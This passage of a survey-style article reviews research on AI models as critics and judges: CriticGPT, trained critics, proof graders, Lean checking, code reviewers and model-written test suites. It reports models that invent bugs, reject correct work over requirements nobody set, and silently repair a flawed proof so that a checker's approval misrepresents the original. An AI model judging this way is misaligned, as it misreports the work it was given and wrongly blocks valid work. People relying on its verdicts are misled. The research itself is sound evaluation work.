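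CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers caution that some people could surely have done better than the model.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivial matters, far more often than people did. The two problems are linked. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance by searching through 28 candidate critiques for the one with the highest value of

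reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

where a larger bonus favours longer critiques. They did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

A final test used answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference reflects both its picking out suspicious answers and its critiques helping contractors see what was wrong. Contractors confirmed no serious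 problem in about three quarters of the flagged answers.

### Scoring a critique by what it leads to

Paying people to plant bugs is expensive, and some later methods instead score a critique by whether it leads to a better answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) paired a critic with a generator that uses critiques to revise its answers to mathematics problems. When they rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was right, the generator spoiled fewer right answers but did not fix many more wrong ones. When they gave a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic helped the generator fix more mistakes but also put more right answers at risk. With either reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

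They therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earned a reward only for a correct verdict on the original answer. In the second, the reward was

(1 if the revised answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is right)

with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 45.7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark unaided. With a critic trained only on example critiques it solved 51.8%, and the critic's verdicts were right 67.6% of the time. With the two-stage critic these figures rose to 58.4% and 85.2%.

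The gains were smaller on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The critic trained on examples lowered the generator's accuracy from 63.4% to 59.5%. Its verdicts were right 68.7% of the time, little better than the 63.4% it would have scored by calling every answer correct. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 78.1% of the time, but it raised the generator's accuracy by only 2.4 points, to 65.8%.

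Detection and explanation seem to be partly linked. Xi and colleagues used the answer key to decide which answers needed revision, so that only the usefulness of the advice mattered, and the two-stage critic still produced the best revisions. But useful advice doesn't necessarily explain the mistake, because a critic that solves the problem itself and supplies the answer earns the full reward whether or not it has identified what was wrong.

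Most writing has no answer key, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to score critiques. The generator revises its answer five times in response to each critique, and the judge compares every revision with the original, in both orders. The critique's score, called critique utility, is the share of these ten comparisons that the revision wins, with a tie counting as half. Training then makes high-scoring critiques more likely.

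They tested the method on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 as the judge. For critics based on Llama-2-7B, average utility rose from 70.8% to 81.1%. Training on a model's direct opinions about which critique was better raised it only to 72.3%. However, when generators rewrote their answers without a critic, GPT-4 still preferred the revision 72.6% of the time. The untrained critic was therefore slightly worse than no critic, and the trained one was 8.5 points better than no critic.

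After training, utility was 90% in dialogue and 77% in summaries, compared with 71% in mathematics and 73% in code. A generator can make a reply more pleasing by expanding or polishing it, but it must fix the error to correct a wrong solution, so the higher utility in dialogue does not show that the critic understood dialogue better. Utility also reflects every bias of the judge, so a critique that prompts the generator to add harmless padding could score well.

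### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Another approach compares models' critiques directly with human ones. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. A judge with a bad argument still chooses correctly about half the time, and training that rewards only the choice then reinforces that argument.

To score the argument itself, they trained a second model on human critiques to list the key points that a good critique should cover. A checker then marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. With m, u and e points of each kind, the critique scores

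2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so three matched points, one missing and one misstated give 6/9, or 0.67. A misstatement costs more than an omission. The critique earns this credit only if the final choice is also right. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples came with a human critique, and the model that lists key points learned to supply them for the rest.

The researchers then checked the critiques that accompanied right choices, and counted a critique as unreliable if it shared no more than half of the human critique's core arguments. For a judge built on Google's Gemma3-12B, 26% of right choices had unreliable critiques when the judge was trained without the critique score, and 17% when it was trained with it. The accuracy of its choices on the same dataset rose only from 76.7% to 77.7%. On six other benchmarks, the critique score made a difference of roughly zero to four points.

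Explanations can therefore improve substantially while verdicts hardly change, and a benchmark that records only verdicts would not show the improvement. The measure is imperfect because a sound critique may differ from the one a person wrote, and because GPT-5.5 judged how well the two agreed. But Li, Wang and colleagues also gave the critiques to other models to help them revise answers in mathematics, code and general requests, and critiques from the full method led to larger improvements.

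### Critiques of safety and ethics

None of these studies reports a separate score for critiques of ethical or safety-related answers. The training data for EnGRICH included choices between safer and less safe responses, but the study measured the quality of critiques on general requests. McAleese and colleagues mention earlier claims that self-correction made models less harmful and improved their moral reasoning. Those gains concern the final answer, and a model could reach a more acceptable one by becoming more cautious, without identifying what was wrong with the first.

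Scoring critiques of moral answers would also be difficult. A planted bug gives contractors something definite to look for, and a key point about a factual error is either right or wrong. Saunders and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, where people want different things, someone may object to any answer. They suggest that a critic could still list the possible objections and let each person decide which ones matter.

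## Mathematics and puzzles

Critics have more definite errors to look for in mathematics than in moral advice, and an answer key or a program can often show whether a judge was right. Checking a solution should also be easier than finding one, according to the search argument. Song and colleagues tested this prediction on seven families of language models by having each model filter its own answers.

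They used *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. Assistant training sometimes gives models practice at judging their own answers, which would have made the results harder to interpret. Each model judged its own 128 answers to every question in one of three ways. Two were described earlier: the quick method (the probability of the word "Correct") and the written method, which ended in either a verdict or a score out of 10. The third was a tournament, in which the model compared answers two at a time and the winners advanced to the next round.

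### School arithmetic

These are the results for nine of the 21 models on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Answers right (%) | Gap, quick | Gap, written score | Gap, tournament | Relative gap, written score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
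| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 12.2 |

Most of the gaps are positive but small. Qwen-2 72B's written scores raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 83.8%, about a ninth of the possible improvement. Its relative gap in the table is higher because that figure is an average over questions. The gaps may be small partly because the models tended to give their own answers high scores, most often 10 out of 10. The three methods caught different mistakes. When the researchers kept only the answers that passed all three (a quick check, a written verdict and a written score),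 Qwen-2 72B's gap rose to 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

Song and colleagues write that small models cannot improve themselves in this way. They report that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have zero or negative gaps under nearly every method. Their figures support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which gained under two of the eight variants they tried. The other two models each gained under seven of the eight, and with the quick method Qwen-2 0.5B gained more than Qwen-2 72B did. The small models did badly at written judging, which never gained them as much as one point.

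The relative gap for written scores grew with the amount of computation used to train a model. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. They call the growth monotonic, but the smaller Qwen-1.5 4B had a higher relative gap (6.9%) than Qwen-1.5 7B (5.5%). The pattern disappeared in two of the three families of assistant models they tested.

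A better generator can raise the relative gap on its own, so the researchers also had models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families judge one another's answers. Larger judges produced larger gaps when the generator was held fixed, so judging improves with size. The gap shrank as the generator got stronger if the judge stayed the same. A small model judging a larger one did not always produce a gain.

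If filtering improves a model's answers, training the model on the filtered answers should improve the model, and the process could then be repeated. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the 72B model as for the 7B one. On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, it took four rounds. Some of the first-round improvement came from the 7B and 14B models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from judging.

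After training, the 7B model was more likely to get a question right within a few attempts, but less likely to get it right within many. It had settled on one answer to each question, and some of those answers were wrong. This loss of variety disappeared when the researchers used the answer key as the judge, but remained when they used the 72B model, because that model also accepted some of the wrong answers the 7B model was settling on.

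### Sudoku

Sudoku should be a better test of the search argument than arithmetic, where checking often means doing the calculation again. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 puzzles, each a 4 × 4 grid to fill with the digits 1 to 4, and let them reason in writing when solving and when checking.

Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the grids it accepted as correct were right. This gain of 17 points was far larger than any model's gain in arithmetic. Qwen-2 7B, which solved 2.1%, gained nothing, and neither did most of the other models, including some large ones. For Llama-2 70B, filtering removed practically all of the few correct grids.

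Checking a completed grid takes twelve simple tests, one for each row, column and box, plus a comparison with the starting digits. A short program does this perfectly, so every grid it accepted would be right. Even the most successful model was therefore a poor checker. Song and colleagues suggest, as an after-the-fact explanation, that the training data probably included checks of mathematical solutions but few checks of sudoku grids. The format may also have made checking harder, because the puzzles came as strings of 16 digits and the model had to pick out every fourth digit to check a column.

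The search argument rests on complexity theory, which has little bearing on puzzles this small. Solving sudoku is hard in the technical sense only as the grid grows, and a 4 × 4 grid has just 288 possible completions, so a program could solve any of these puzzles by trying them all. Complexity theory also describes how the work grows for the best possible procedure, which a particular model may not have learned. A model that never learned to check columns reliably does not benefit from how easy they are to check.

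Newer models can judge small formal claims almost perfectly. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove that two programs do the same thing, without help from the proof checker. They also judged individual logical claims of the kind used in such proofs. GPT-6.1-Sol produced acceptable proofs for 94% of 200 pairs of programs and judged 99.98% of the claims correctly. GPT-6-Luna scored 40.5% on the proofs and 98.2% on the claims.

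Luna's much higher score for judging could come entirely from the length of the task, because it was scored on writing whole proofs but judging single claims. If a proof required 50 independent judgments, and each was right 98.2% of the time, all 50 would be right only about 40% of the time. A fairer comparison would have the judge assess whole proofs too.

### Grading whole proofs

Checking the final answer is a poor way to grade a proof, because a flawed argument can reach a true conclusion and many problems ask only for a proof. Unless the proof is written in a formal language, experts have to supply the reference verdict, usually a mark from 0 to 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

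Experts don't always agree, even in mathematics. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 90.4% for agreement between graders at competitions where a solution either passes or fails. If the graders' errors are independent, each grader is right about 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the raters of summaries discussed earlier. Agreement is lower when graders use the full scale. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked the 48 resulting solutions, giving the same mark to 58% of them and marks within one point of each other to 85%.

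The researchers then had 20 models grade the same solutions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76, and no model agreed with the experts' marks that well. The researchers improved the grading by having a model defend each possible mark, from 0 to 7, and then rate how fair each defence was. This method agreed with the experts 26% better than the best earlier one. Choosing among marks that already have a defence seems to be easier than producing a mark from nothing.

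*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler judgement, whether a proof deserves full marks. The judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models, saw no reference solution or marking scheme. On proofs of olympiad problems written by models and graded by people, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This range is narrow for models of such different sizes, which suggests that judging proofs depends less on scale than one might expect.

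However, the small models were much less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times, and the share of cases in which all three agreed was up to 25 points lower for the small models than for the large ones. The small models also accepted flawed proofs more often, by about 13 points on average, but the two groups differed by only about one point in how often they rejected correct proofs.

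The wording of the prompt affected how well every model judged proofs. A prompt telling the judge to check the proof strictly, step by step, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points because the model began to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a judge working step by step can miss a later part of the proof that justifies an earlier one. In the map argument, judging was a set of local checks, but in an ordinary written proof the justification for a step may appear elsewhere or be left to the reader.

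Naik and colleagues read the flawed proofs that judges had accepted and found two common failures. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it. In other cases it identified a missing justification, invented one, and accepted the proof as though the writer had provided it.

The researchers made use of the second failure by writing a prompt that asks the judge to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs any real repair. This was one of twelve prompts, each with a different way of looking for errors. Using all twelve, the 120B version of GPT-OSS, an open model, found 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the best single prompt. Some of the prompts also led it to reject more than a third of correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set for everyday grading, in which a proof passes only if at least eight of twelve verdicts are favourable. On one collection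 of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, so the small model was evidently better at finding errors than its first verdicts showed.

### Can practice at solving make a better judge?

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four commercial models of 2026 judged olympiad proofs from a collection that Naik and colleagues had also used. Balanced accuracy was 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 81.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 80.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, so these models still misjudged a substantial share of proofs. The two studies used different prompts, so their scores can't show whether judges improved during the year.

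The main purpose of the study was to train small judges without paying experts to label proofs. A model wrote each proof twice, sentence by sentence, once in ordinary English and once in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Where the Lean version first failed, the researchers labelled that English sentence and everything after it incorrect. A second model discarded failures that came only from the formal syntax. They then trained a judge to label the English sentences, with the reward

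0.7 × step score + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right)

For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the judge accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. A judge that accepts every step, or rejects every step, normally scores zero.

This training raised a 4B Qwen model's balanced accuracy on the olympiad proofs from 53.8%, barely better than guessing, to 66.4%. Training the same model to *solve* 19,200 mathematics problems instead resulted in a balanced accuracy of 52.4%. Practice at solving did not improve judging in this one small model, although stronger solvers tend to be better judges across different models.

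Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also built a test of 200 proofs from the same material. Each of the four commercial models labelled every step correctly in between 72% and 80% of the proofs. All four got the same 26 proofs wrong, whereas fewer than one such proof would be expected if their errors were independent. The models may share a weakness, but some of the test's own labels are probably wrong too. Claude Opus 5 checked 30 steps from each of two common types of labelled error, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of each 30 to be sound. According to the researchers, most of these were correct mathematics labelled as errors because the Lean version had failed for formal reasons.

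### When a model judges its own proof

Research problems have no marking scheme, and often the only judge available is the kind of model that wrote the proof. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to prove new theorems. A model that checked its proof in the same conversation tended to accept its own errors. The researchers first moved the checking to a separate call, so that the judge couldn't see the reasoning behind the proof. The judge still often missed subtle flaws when it was the same model as the generator, presumably because it tended to reason the same way. The paper doesn't give error rates for this stage, but the account fits the evidence from other subjects that models are lenient towards their own mistakes.

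The judge also missed important faults when it had to check the problem statement, the citations and the logic at once. Generators changed the problem, for example by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case, and then presented the result as a proof of the original theorem. A judge that looks only for errors in the argument will accept such a proof, because the argument is sound.

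An and colleagues therefore divided the work into stages. One stage compares the problem statement with the original word by word and checks the citations, among other things, and a later stage examines the argument step by step. With GPT-5.5 as both generator and judge, the system accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. This is encouraging, but with so few accepted proofs, the true error rate among them could be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. Even if it rejects a lot of good work, such a strict judge could be very useful to a mathematician who only wants to see proofs worth reading.

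### Leaving the verdict to a program

A proof checker removes the need to trust the model's judgment of the argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one whose every step has passed a check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. The writer states the theorem in Lean's language and supplies a proof, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows. (Like any program, Lean can have bugs, and it has had at least one of the kind that could let a false proof through.)

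With such a checker, a generator that usually fails can still be useful. If each attempt at a proof had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof about 95% of the time, and the checker would identify it. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports that an agent working with Lean solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

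The best-known example is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point under the equations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that this can happen, along with a version in Lean. Mathematicians working on related results had also come to rely on Lean to check proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean verification was not finished.

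### What remains to be judged

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to state it for all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

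In this case nobody could prove the faulty statement. A misstated theorem that is still true, perhaps because it is weaker than the intended one, is more dangerous, since it can have a valid proof.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but it doesn't address the problem most experts had in mind. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official wording from 2000 allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a very specific, contrived force, so it settles the problem as written, but most experts were thinking of a fluid with no such force. Three other mathematicians soon proved that the blow-up disappears without the force, so the method can't be extended to the problem that interested those experts. Deciding whether the proof answers the right question took people who knew why the question mattered.

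Reading the formal statement can itself be a large task. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a mistake in such a long list would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. Other mismatches are easier to find. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed that the code stated its main theorem.

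A formal proof also doesn't certify the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the formal and written versions of OpenAI's proof and found places where they differ. In one, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore too weak to confirm the written step. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say a reader still has to check it in the usual way.

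Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so it is little evidence of how often a model would mistranslate an ordinary paper. In a simpler and more informative example, they gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The claim is true because the polynomial equals (x + 1)(x − 1)², but the proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Like the judges that supplied missing justifications, the model had repaired the argument it was supposed to test, and a user who saw only Lean's approval could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

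## Code and the writing of checks

Programmers usually work from an ordinary-language description of what a program must do, rather than a formal specification. They may also have a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. They can evaluate a program by reading it, running existing tests, or writing new ones.

Suppose a cook wants a function that takes a list of oven times and returns two dishes that together take exactly an hour. Given dishes of 10, 20, 40 and 50 minutes, it could correctly return either 10 and 50 or 20 and 40. Someone reading a program for this task may overlook that it sometimes picks the same 30-minute dish twice. Existing tests will catch that mistake only if one of them uses a list with only one 30-minute dish. Someone writing a new test may accept only 10 and 50, which would fail a correct program that returns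 20 and 40.

### Reading the program

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to competition programming problems. In the main task, one program in each pair had passed all the problem's tests and the other had failed at least one. The judge had to pick the right one without running either, and saw each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 82%. Models that did not reason at length mostly scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

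Mistakes were harder to spot in programs written by stronger generators. Twelve judges averaged 79% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In another task, the judges chose between two tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output. This was the hardest task for most judges, and Gemini's accuracy fell to 79%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training data contains fewer tests than programs, and that a test alone gives the judge less information. The task may also be hard because checking an expected output means working it out, which takes much of the effort of solving the problem.

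Newer judges do much better on short functions with planted bugs. Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on such functions in Python and Java. The models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the share of correct programs rejected to 16.0%. Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had found the same tendency in older models, but with far more false rejections. By Farrag's average of their results, those models rejected 42% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 61% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

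Being able to run code did not prevent false rejections. Farrag also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra and had permission to run Python. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running the fix could show whether it worked, but not whether the original program was wrong.

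### Judging one's own programs

None of these figures compares judging with writing. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write programs and then judge each with a single "yes" or "no". The problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming contests) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks). The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others using the filtering formula given earlier. The gaps are in percentage points.

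| Model and problems | Programs right (%) | Programs accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Accepted programs right (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, contests | 55.3 | 58.3 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, practical tasks | 40.2 | 71.7 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 5.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, contests | 80.4 | 44.6 | 62.8 | 89.4 | 9.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, practical tasks | 45.8 | 42.6 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 13.6 |

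Filtering helps in every row, even though gpt-oss rejected about half of its own correct contest programs. (It normally reasons before answering, and having to reply in one word cost it some accuracy.)

These gaps look larger than those in school arithmetic, but they are calculated across all the problems together, so a judge can also do well by recognising hard problems. Campos and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen3-Coder. Across contest problems in three programming languages, it gave a passing program a higher probability of "yes" than a failing one about 76% of the time, compared with 63% when both programs were attempts at the same problem.

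### Running tests that already exist

A good test suite avoids these reading errors, but published suites are often worse than they look. Farrag found that the tests released with Jin and Chen's version of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, contained checks but never called them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 buggy ones. The tests released for another set, QuixBugs, did run, but 35 of the 40 buggy programs passed them.

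Even stronger public test suites missed errors. Farrag ran the programs through these suites, then looked for inputs on which the programs that passed would fail. He found 79 faulty programs, many with faults that appear only with very large or negative numbers. A systematic check of rejected programs found 39 of the 79, and a judge had already named the fault in 29 of those. With corrected reference verdicts, the judges' false rejection rate for bare verdicts fell from 10.6% to 3.7%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the search concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected.

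In this case, reading caught mistakes that the tests had missed. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, also found mistakes in published mechanical checkers. They dropped 45 of the 267 tasks they had collected because the checkers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of those 45 tasks, the checker counted skipped tests as passed.

### Writing the checks

*VerifierBench* mainly tested how well models write mechanical checkers themselves. An AI agent received the same instructions and software environment as somebody doing the task, and had to write a program to accept or reject any proposed solution. Yin and colleagues then ran each checker on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all for the 222 remaining tasks. These included a reference solution to each task, valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes, and attempts to trick the checker.

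All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions and accepted 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with checkers that rejected 95% of the invalid solutions and accepted 67% of the valid ones. On the 47 software-repair tasks, the averages over all models were 91% of invalid solutions rejected and 40% of valid ones accepted.

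The high rejection rates are partly misleading, because a checker that rejects everything rejects every invalid solution. In a separate run, 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 checkers rejected every solution to their task, and these 75 produced 94% of the model's false rejections. The published averages imply that the other 147 checkers accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones.

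Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 checkers that had rejected valid solutions and found that each imposed a requirement that was not in the task. One task was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The checker rejected any fix that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes and all four valid fixes in the hidden set included one. The agent had tested its checker on a fix of its own, but that fix changed a different file, so the test did not expose the mistake.

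In eight of the 16 cases, the agent's own trials shared the checker's mistaken assumption in this way. In the other eight, the agent submitted the checker without having seen it accept a complete solution. For example, one checker for a banking task omitted a harmless look-up from its list of permitted operations, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent had used up its test runs before it could discover the error. Yin and colleagues picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

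*VerifierBench* doesn't report how often the same models could do the tasks, but two other benchmarks compare writing a program with writing a specification for it. In *VeriContest* (2026), models either solved competition problems or stated in a formal language what a correct solution must do:

| Model | Correct programs (%) | Correct specifications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5 | 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 27.2 |
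| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 22.6 |

The researchers attribute the difference to models having less experience with formal specifications than with code. That can't easily explain the results of *CodeSpecBench* (2026), where 15 models wrote their specifications in ordinary Python. There too, models passed more often with solutions than with specifications.

### Leaving out right answers

A generator needs to find only one right answer, while the author of a checker must allow for all of them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* isolates this difficulty with a task that needs almost no knowledge. A model sees 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". As a judge, it says whether each word fits the rule, one word at a time, and as an author it lists all the words that fit.

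The largest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 score of 0.77 as a judge and 0.48 as an author. The 3B version scored 0.60 and 0.26. With whole numbers and rules such as "is even", the 72B model judged perfectly but scored 0.79 when listing.

The researchers explain that a judge makes one decision about a given candidate, whereas an author has to produce candidates one after another and decide when to stop. Writing a specification is in this sense a form of generation. Part of the difficulty was listing the words correctly, since 42% of the words the 3B model listed weren't among the 15 it had seen. But the larger models rarely made that mistake, and they still did worse as authors than as judges when they only had to tick boxes beside the words.

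Two changes nearly removed the gap. Even the 3B model scored 0.999 when asked to write the rule as a short Python function instead of listing the words. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering raised its score for listing from 0.67 to 0.98, about the same as its score for judging. In both cases the model had a simple rule that it, or a computer, could apply to each word in turn.

Where no such rule is available, a reviewer may not notice what is missing. As with missing qualifications in factual answers, it has to supply what was left out. The researchers gave models lists of synonyms with either two wrong words added or two right ones removed. Qwen2.5-7B and 14B caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72B model restored 38%, largely by suggesting many more words. Even when nothing was missing, it suggested more than five additions per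 list.

### Test suites that reject correct programs

The same researchers had models write test suites for 164 Python exercises from the descriptions alone. They then ran each suite on programs known to be correct or wrong. Suites by the four Qwen2.5 models rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

When the same models judged these programs, their F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. These scores overstate how well the models judged, because about 63% of the programs were correct and accepting every program would give an F1 of 0.78. Two of the four models scored below that. The 72B model did judge programs more accurately than the test suites it wrote. Its F1 of 0.90 implies a balanced accuracy between 80% and 90%, compared with 69% for its test suites.

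Stronger models had the same trouble. The test suites that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote without reasoning accepted 36% and 44% of the correct programs, respectively. On a sample of 80 exercises, reasoning raised Opus's figure from 49% to 79%, but GPT-5.1's fell from 39% to 32%, which may be due to chance.

Test suites only partly resemble the word lists. A suite that rejects correct programs has in effect left out right answers, but usually because one of its checks is wrong, not because a case is missing. In a separate audit of 164 suites written by the 14B model, 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution because a check failed. Many of these checks had the wrong expected output. Others required the program to raise an error on inputs the description never mentioned.

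Generated tests can also be too lenient. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 7B model's tests often failed to separate correct programs from incorrect ones, apparently because they didn't cover the behaviour in which the programs differed. When a 32B model wrote the tests instead, the accuracy of the selected programs changed by only about one percentage point.

An overly strict test suite can still be a good filter. Of the programs that the 72B model's suites accepted, 96% were correct. But those suites accepted the reference solution to only 39% of the exercises, so on many of the others a user could keep sampling programs without any passing. If a developer used such suites to assign rewards in training, the model would often get no reward for correct programs.

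### What a correct program supplies

Most test suites were either sound or badly broken, so a single correct program was enough to tell them apart. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, suites that accepted the reference solution rejected at most about 5% of other correct programs. However, only 5% to 39% of suites passed this check, depending on the model. The same check would have exposed the 75 useless checkers in *VerifierBench*.

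The researchers repaired many of the remaining suites. They kept the 14B model's inputs, ran the reference solution on them, and replaced each wrong expected output with the solution's output, which raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. The usable suites, original and repaired, together rejected 95% of wrong programs and only 4% of correct ones, or 7.5% when the correct programs came from other model families. The model had chosen inputs that exposed errors but had often miscalculated the correct outputs.

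Much of the advantage of evaluating code over writing it therefore comes from already having a correct program or test suite. If no sound test suite exists, whoever writes one has to work out what the program should do in each case, which is a large part of writing the program. The suite can be tested against a correct program, but on a new task that program may be what the user is trying to obtain.

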